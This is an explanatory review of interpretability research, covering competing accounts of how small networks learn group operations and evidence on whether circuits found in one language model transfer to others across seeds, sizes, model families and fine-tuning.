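Suppose we want to know whether two shuffles in a row move the object in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves it to some position i, and the second moves whatever is in position j to position 1, so the object ends in position 1 exactly when i = j. One type of unit adds -4, -2, 0, 2 or 4 for the five values of i, and 4, 2, 0, -2 or -4 for the five values of j, so its total is 0 exactly when i = j. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of start and end positions, and together their answers identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles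 for which the answer to one question is "yes" form a coset, the set we get by combining one fixed element with every member of a smaller group inside the group.

In over 99% of the hidden units, activations varied less within the cosets of some smaller group than overall. When Stander and colleagues removed the remaining units from the S5 networks, 126 of the 128 networks lost no accuracy. To test the cancellation directly, they reversed the sign of both numbers, which left accuracy at 100% because totals of 0 stay at 0. Reversing only one reduced accuracy to 0%. Replacing relu with the absolute value, which distinguishes zero from negative totals as well as from positive ones, reduced the error. They point out that the representation account doesn't predict this last result.

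### Cosets or representations?

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the representation account fits cosets equally well. For example, we can write each shuffle as a five-by-five matrix with a 1 for every move from one position to another, and these matrices are a representation of S5. For a possible answer c, the trace of the matrix for (ab)c⁻¹ is the number of starting positions from which ab and c move the object to the same place. It is 5 if c is right and 3 if c differs from the right answer by one swap. The trace also equals the number of the 25 questions whose answer is "yes" for both ab and c, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether a network computes a trace or counts shared cosets.

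The representation and coset accounts disagree about the intermediate steps. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for a one-dimensional representation that records whether a shuffle consists of an even or odd number of swaps. They also found that circuits from different runs could use the cosets of the same smaller group but concentrate on different representations. These circuits are different under the representation account but the same under the coset account.

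In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) tried to settle the dispute by turning an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. As in the proof about network B's output, anything the explanation leaves out weakens the bound. A strong bound is therefore good evidence that an explanation covers most of what matters in that network. It doesn't rule out every other explanation, since two compatible accounts could both support a strong bound.

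Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, describe Wu and colleagues' work as reconciling the two accounts, and their own experiments suggest that the accounts are more similar than they appear. They prove that the symmetry of a group's multiplication table determines a single family of subspaces for the embeddings, with one subspace for each set of representations. For S5, the smallest subspaces that meet their requirements have 16 of the 120 possible dimensions. Networks confined to one of these subspaces from the start generalised after 150 training steps, compared with 64,050 for ordinary networks.

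When Jeong and colleagues instead confined networks to a five-dimensional subspace based on cosets, accuracy stayed below 2%. When they extended the subspace to 17 dimensions, the networks trained successfully as quickly as before. These sizes match the shuffling example, where the five questions about where one object ends up span five dimensions and all 25 questions span 17, which are the 16 dimensions of one representation and a constant. The full set of coset questions therefore contains almost the same information as the representation. Stander and colleagues' account uses all 25 questions, so the failure of the smaller subspace doesn't count against it.

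Twenty networks trained without restrictions ended with a median of 90% of their embeddings in one of the 16-dimensional subspaces, up from 13% at the start. Eight of them ended between 33% and 57% but still solved the task. Two such subspaces meet the requirements equally well, and all twenty networks had more of their embeddings in the same one, but a small push towards the other at the start of training changed this. The agreement between seeds may therefore be a default of this training setup rather than a requirement of the task.

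### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, argues that the clock, pizza and coset circuits all carry out one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and the two cosets have only one member in common.

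This doesn't work directly if p is prime, because modular addition then has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5. Only the right answer, 1, is in both sets.

They also prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4, out of a maximum score of 4. This result is consistent with the three to five frequencies found in Nanda and colleagues' networks. In tests on networks with one to four layers, replacing hidden units with fitted waves preserved accuracy across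 many training settings.

But much of the algorithm's generality comes from leaving out the step on which the clock and the pizza differ, which is how a network gets from waves in a and b to a wave in a + b. The algorithm therefore can't be used to predict that the pizza's scores will fall when a and b are far apart. McCracken and colleagues accept this, since they define an algorithm as a strategy of the whole network that different circuits can carry out. They also acknowledge that any wave-shaped unit satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The theorem therefore adds no test beyond showing that the units are waves. The account still excludes some networks, such as one that memorised its sums.

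### Did the clock ever exist?

Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks have the same circuits, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Before relu, a typical unit in the first hidden layer computes roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

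where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the shifts are equal, the unit depends only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which is the pizza's average multiplied by 2. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these two sums fill a disc, whereas a clock would produce a circle. In both a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation among units of one frequency, and the points formed a disc.

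If this is right, the clock account is wrong about an intermediate step and isn't just a more detailed description of the same algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' finding that products of waves fit most hidden units well could still be correct. They measured the units after relu, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured them before, and applying relu to a sum of waves creates product terms.

However, the paper's own measurements don't fully support the claim that the circuits are the same. On distance irrelevance, networks with fixed and ordinary attention were fairly similar, with a statistical distance of 0.21, compared with 1.25 for the most different pair of architectures. On gradient symmetricity, the distance was 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.35. Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a wave in a + b, as we would expect if attention did some of the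 multiplying. Elsewhere, the paper concludes that both kinds of transformer are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with calling both pizzas. The evidence for similar shapes in the first layer is stronger than the evidence for identical mechanisms.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also offer a description that covers networks whose units don't form discs. The two input circles together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the network maps each point on the torus to a point on the circle of answers. But modular addition has this form once we place the numbers on circles. The description is therefore true of any network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with the right answer on a circle, whatever it computes in between. Sun and Toneva showed why a comparison of mechanisms needs a fixed level of detail, and at this level the networks can differ very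 little.

### What a claim about all the networks would need

Each account would need different additions to be true of every network in these studies:

| Account | What it would have to add |
|---|---|
| Clock | The frequencies in each network, and where the network multiplies waves at each one |
| Clock or pizza | Which method the network uses at each frequency, and how attention and width affect this |
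| Representations | Which representations each network learns, and whether multiplying matrices is a step or only a summary of the scores |
| Cosets | Which smaller groups each network uses, and approximate cosets when p is prime |
| Approximate remainder theorem | The conditions under which a few frequencies are enough, and how the network combines the waves |

The condition in the last row matters because one-layer networks without learned embeddings typically use all the available frequencies rather than a few. McCracken and colleagues found that adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

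None of these additions would cover Zhong and colleagues' networks without circular embeddings. Excluding those networks by definition would make the circle an assumption of the account instead of a finding. It would be more informative to report how often each solution appears for a given architecture, training method and range of seeds. Such a claim can be true even if some networks do something else.

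## Which findings about language models carry over to other models?

A researcher can train a one-layer network hundreds of times and count how often each algorithm appears. Few researchers can do that with a language model, so they usually find a circuit in one model and must judge whether it holds for another. The other model may differ only in its random seed, or it may have a different size, architecture or training history. Less of a circuit tends to carry over when the models are less alike, but size and family are imperfect guides to how much will carry over.

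### The same recipe with a new seed

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model distinguish two senses of a word. "Lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a useful head should attend from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". They measured how much a model's activations for the ambiguous word differed between two sentences, and how well these differences predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the differences explained 15% of the variance in the ratings. Ablating two heads in layer 3 reduced this figure more than ablating two other heads in the same layer.

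They then searched for such heads in nine versions of the model trained with different seeds. In all of them, attention to the informative word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the versions and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott didn't repeat the ablations on these versions, so the comparison shows where and when the attention pattern appears, but not whether it has the same effect in each version.

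A change of layer matters little if the head does the same job in both layers. Two models differ more seriously if they seem identical in training but follow different rules on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The models could classify the training strings correctly by checking either that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets also nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The test strings, such as "))((", satisfied only the first rule.

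All 270 models got at least 99% of ordinary strings right. On the test strings, most models followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, and a small third group only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one. Similarly, Networks A and B agree on the four binary inputs but differ at (0.5, 0.5).

Seeds account for only some of this variety. The models came in 18 configurations, which differed in depth, number of heads and weight decay. The 15 models in each configuration differed only in starting weights and data order. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on their settings and seed. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports a related experiment on turning statements into questions, in which models trained with some seeds never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on familiar sentences was stable throughout training,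 but their accuracy on a new kind of sentence kept rising and falling.

Li and colleagues could partly predict from a model's attention on ordinary strings which rule it would follow. In some models, a head's attention distinguished the brackets that broke the nesting rule from the others, and these models usually followed that rule on the test strings. The researchers then forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position. As expected, models with one type of these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule. Models with the other, more common type became better at it, so their original attention patterns had made them worse at applying the rule those patterns predicted.

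A finding can therefore carry over to new models as a statistical sign but not as a mechanism. Forcing equal attention also lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects there correlated only weakly with its effects on the test strings. Testing a circuit only on ordinary strings would have revealed little about what the same heads do on unusual ones.

### Another size or checkpoint

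In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the name task and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. At each checkpoint, they used an automatic method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

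The heads in these circuits changed even when performance didn't. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in layer 5 that had helped continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function just as one in layer 11 gained it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the name circuit of the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training and divided it into three steps. They then measured how much of each step's effect came from heads of the expected types. The share was above 70% for the last step, in which heads raise or lower the scores of names, and generally above 50% for the other two. The shares stayed fairly level when individual heads changed roles and were also high in larger models.

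This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm is stable, but where the share is 50%, half of a step's effect comes from heads that don't fit the description. The measure for the first step also counts induction heads and duplicate token heads together, so it can't show that the larger models' circuits use duplicate token heads and the 160-million-parameter model's circuit doesn't. The models share an algorithm if its first step is described as "detect the repeated name", but not if the description specifies which kind of head detects it.

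Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task, so ablating a single head may affect them less. Rivière and Trott found that ablating their chosen heads did about one-thirtieth as much damage in a 410-million-parameter model as in the 14-million-parameter one. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and some of them probably overlap in function.

The heads in the two models also generalised differently. When Rivière and Trott inserted words to make phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the small model attended mainly to "of". It had apparently helped with word senses by looking back one token, where the informative word usually was. Several heads in the larger model still attended to the informative word, and some did so whether it was a noun or a verb. Someone extrapolating from the small model would correctly predict that the larger one has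 heads that attend to informative words, but would underestimate how flexible they are.

### Another family of models

Researchers have compared the name circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia, which come from different developers. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model where Wang and colleagues found it. All the types of head from the original circuit were active, but one type behaved differently.

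In GPT-2 small, attention heads called negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding head attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. In Merullo and colleagues' tests, this head was the most important for the output. Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads in Pythia also help, by lowering the score of the name that occurs most often.

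| Part of the name circuit | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inhibition heads that redirect the name movers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads that lower a name's score | Lower the right name | Lower the repeated name | Lower the repeated name |

In the last row, GPT-2 Medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small, so a model's family doesn't predict this detail. The detail matters for interventions because ablating these heads should raise the logit difference in GPT-2 small and lower it in the other two models.

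The connection between inhibition heads and name movers carries over better. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 6 of Pythia-160M that inhibits a name mover in layer 9. The layer 6 head acts mainly through a single component of what it writes to the residual stream, as inhibition heads do in GPT-2. In Trott's terms, the two models correspond in the relations between these heads, although the heads are in different places.

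Merullo and colleagues also report that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their most important heads. The second task was to name the colour of an object in a list. The overlap shows that a model can reuse its parts for different tasks, but a comparison within one model can't establish whether two models have the same parts.

### Other architectures and kinds of input

There is less evidence about models that aren't transformers. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found similar mechanisms in transformers and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Mamba has no attention heads, so a claim about them can't be true of it, but a claim such as "one part marks what came before each token, and a later part uses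 the marks to continue a repeated pattern" could be true of both. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

Even within one model, a circuit may not carry over from text to images. Shao and colleagues cite a study by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), which found that in models that handle both, circuits for the same task can differ in structure depending on the kind of input. For example, the circuit that counts items in a written list might not be the one that counts items in a picture. An explanation of such a model should state which kind of input it covers.

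### After fine-tuning

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. The attention heads keep the same numbers, but what they do could change. Shao and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2024) as evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms rather than replacing them. That study covered models with 7 billion parameters and the task of tracking which object is where.

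The result is encouraging for abilities that the base model already has. It is less informative about behaviour that fine-tuning introduces, such as consistently refusing harmful requests, because the base model may have no complete circuit for it.

Fine-tuning can give a feature new effects without changing what activates it. Suppose a direction in a base model is active when a text describes a crime, and the model uses it only to predict words that fit the subject. Fine-tuning could leave the direction unchanged but train later layers to produce a refusal when it is strongly active. The label "active on descriptions of crimes" would still be correct, but an account of what the feature does in the base model would be incomplete for the fine-tuned model. Someone who reuses a label after fine-tuning should therefore repeat the ablations as well as check what activates the feature.

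### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

Shao and colleagues tried to transfer circuits directly. For a given task, they start with a score for each attention head and each block of ordinary units in a small model, which estimates how much that component matters. A learned matrix W converts these scores into scores for the components of a larger model:

large-model scores = small-model scores × W

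Each large-model score then becomes a number m between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the component's normal activation survives:

new activation = m·(normal activation) + (1 - m)·(activation on an altered prompt)

Training adjusts W to keep the large model's output close to normal and the average m small. The method does not require a known circuit for the large model, but training W takes many runs of that model.

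Shao and colleagues tested each predicted circuit by keeping only its highest-ranked components and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remained. They combined the results for many circuit sizes into one score, then compared it with the score of a standard attribution method applied directly to the large model. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions. The last column shows the transferred circuit's advantage over a random matrix as a share of the direct method's advantage.

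| Small model → large model | Random matrix | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

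Shao and colleagues instead divide the transferred score by the direct score, which gives 28% to 33% for Qwen. This ratio overstates the transfer, because a random matrix already gets about a quarter of the direct score.

The transferred circuits for the Llama models score about the same in all three rows. Transfer looks successful for the 3B model mainly because the direct method did poorly there. Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner results in smaller models, so a small model's circuit can be a better guide than a direct search. That may be true in some cases, but it doesn't explain why the direct method did twice as well on the 8B model as on the 3B one.

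Transfer succeeded most clearly on arithmetic in the 3B model. The transferred circuits scored 0.51 on addition and 0.49 on subtraction, while the direct method scored 0.26 and 0.25, no better than chance. In each case, W had been trained on the other arithmetic task but not on the one being tested. None of the training tasks was as similar to the name task, on which the transferred circuit scored only 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the direct method.

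W seems to capture a real correspondence between the models. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's scores among its components, the results for the 3B model fell to between 0.25 and 0.28 on four of the six tasks. Matching layers by relative depth did no better than a random matrix.

But even a successful transfer provides only a ranking of components. It can show that a head in the large model probably matters for choosing a name, but not whether the head detects the repetition or copies the answer. Researchers would still need experiments on the large model to establish each head's role, though the ranking could help them decide where to start.

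### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can also look for shared features by training a single dictionary on the activations of two models. Each feature then has one strength on a given text and a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has a substantial norm in both models, the same label may work for both. Training a single dictionary avoids having to match two separate ones, whose differences might come from the autoencoders' random seeds rather than from the models.

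Models can share a dictionary but use its features differently. Network B and the variant that computes OR from the same hidden layer have identical hidden activations, so any dictionary would represent them with the same features. But when both inputs are on, the second unit lowers the output by 2 in network B and by 1 in the variant. With a shared dictionary, researchers can reuse labels for what activates a feature, but they must intervene on each model separately to learn what the feature does.

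### Do better models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more similar as the models improve, despite differences in architecture, training data and even modality. This may be because the models are all approaching an accurate statistical model of the same world. If capable models did come to represent the world in the same way, we might expect their circuits to become more alike as well.

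*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, citing studies that find similarities across architectures and modalities, and even with the human brain. It adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging towards.

The strength of the evidence depends on how one measures the similarity between two models. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among inputs, while others check only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Suppose one model places three texts at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. Each text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distances are very different.

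Large models can also look more similar by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 6-layer models offer 36 pairs, while two 48-layer models offer 2,304. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for such effects by measuring how much similarity remains when the inputs are randomly re-paired. According to the summary of its results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the rise in overall similarity with model size. The rise in neighbour agreement remained, meaning that larger models were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, though not in how close they placed them.

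Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Untrained models pose a stronger challenge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment, a measure of overall similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Some of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their shared architecture. Heap and colleagues similarly found interpretable features in untrained networks. The similarity between the trained models was also concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

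The paper acknowledges that the comparison with random weights doesn't refute the hypothesis, since training could first make models less alike and then bring the better ones closer together. But the result weakens the case for inferring similar circuits from similar representations. If models are similar mainly in how they represent their inputs, a feature label may carry over to another model even though the steps that turn the feature into an answer do not.

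### What predicts transfer so far

The best-supported predictor of whether a finding carries over to another model is whether the two models share starting weights. An attention head that does a particular job stays in the same place after fine-tuning, but when a model is retrained from scratch with only the random seed changed, the head that does that job can end up in a different layer.

Shared training data probably matters too, though it is hard to separate from other causes. All Pythia models are trained on the same text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common tasks before rare ones, which would explain why models of different sizes acquire the same heads at similar times. If so, the timing may differ in a model trained on different text. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves a more direct result for a shallow transformer. If the distances between repeated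 tokens in the training sequences are diverse enough, the model learns an induction head, which works on new contexts. Otherwise, it memorises positions and fails on new contexts.

The evidence on scale is mixed. Larger Pythia models generally kept more of the same components in their circuits as training continued. Shao and colleagues' Llama results suggest that circuits transfer less well between models that differ more in size. But in the Qwen family, circuits from the 0.5B model transferred better to the 3B model than to the 1.5B model, so the size difference can't be the only factor.

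Trott proposes that a mechanism is more likely to recur in other models if it is closely tied to the training objective. Induction heads are a good example because they operate on tokens, the model's inputs, and continuing a repeated sequence directly helps to predict the next token. A mechanism that researchers define by a human concept, such as distinguishing word senses, would be less likely to recur. The head in the 14-million-parameter model that only looked back one token fits this idea, since the model had learned something simpler than the concept the researchers were studying.

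How researchers word a claim also affects whether it transfers. Biderman and colleagues argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level, because the neurons involved change between models and checkpoints. They recommend describing mechanisms at a level that stays the same. But researchers can't know which level that is until they have studied several models, and Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers show that even the general rule can vary.

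Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those in wide use in 2026. The Pythia and GPT-2 circuits come from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues note that most direct searches for circuits use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, with a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla as a notable exception. Tigges and colleagues also chose simple tasks so that even their weaker models could learn them. They think it very possible that models would differ more on harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms.
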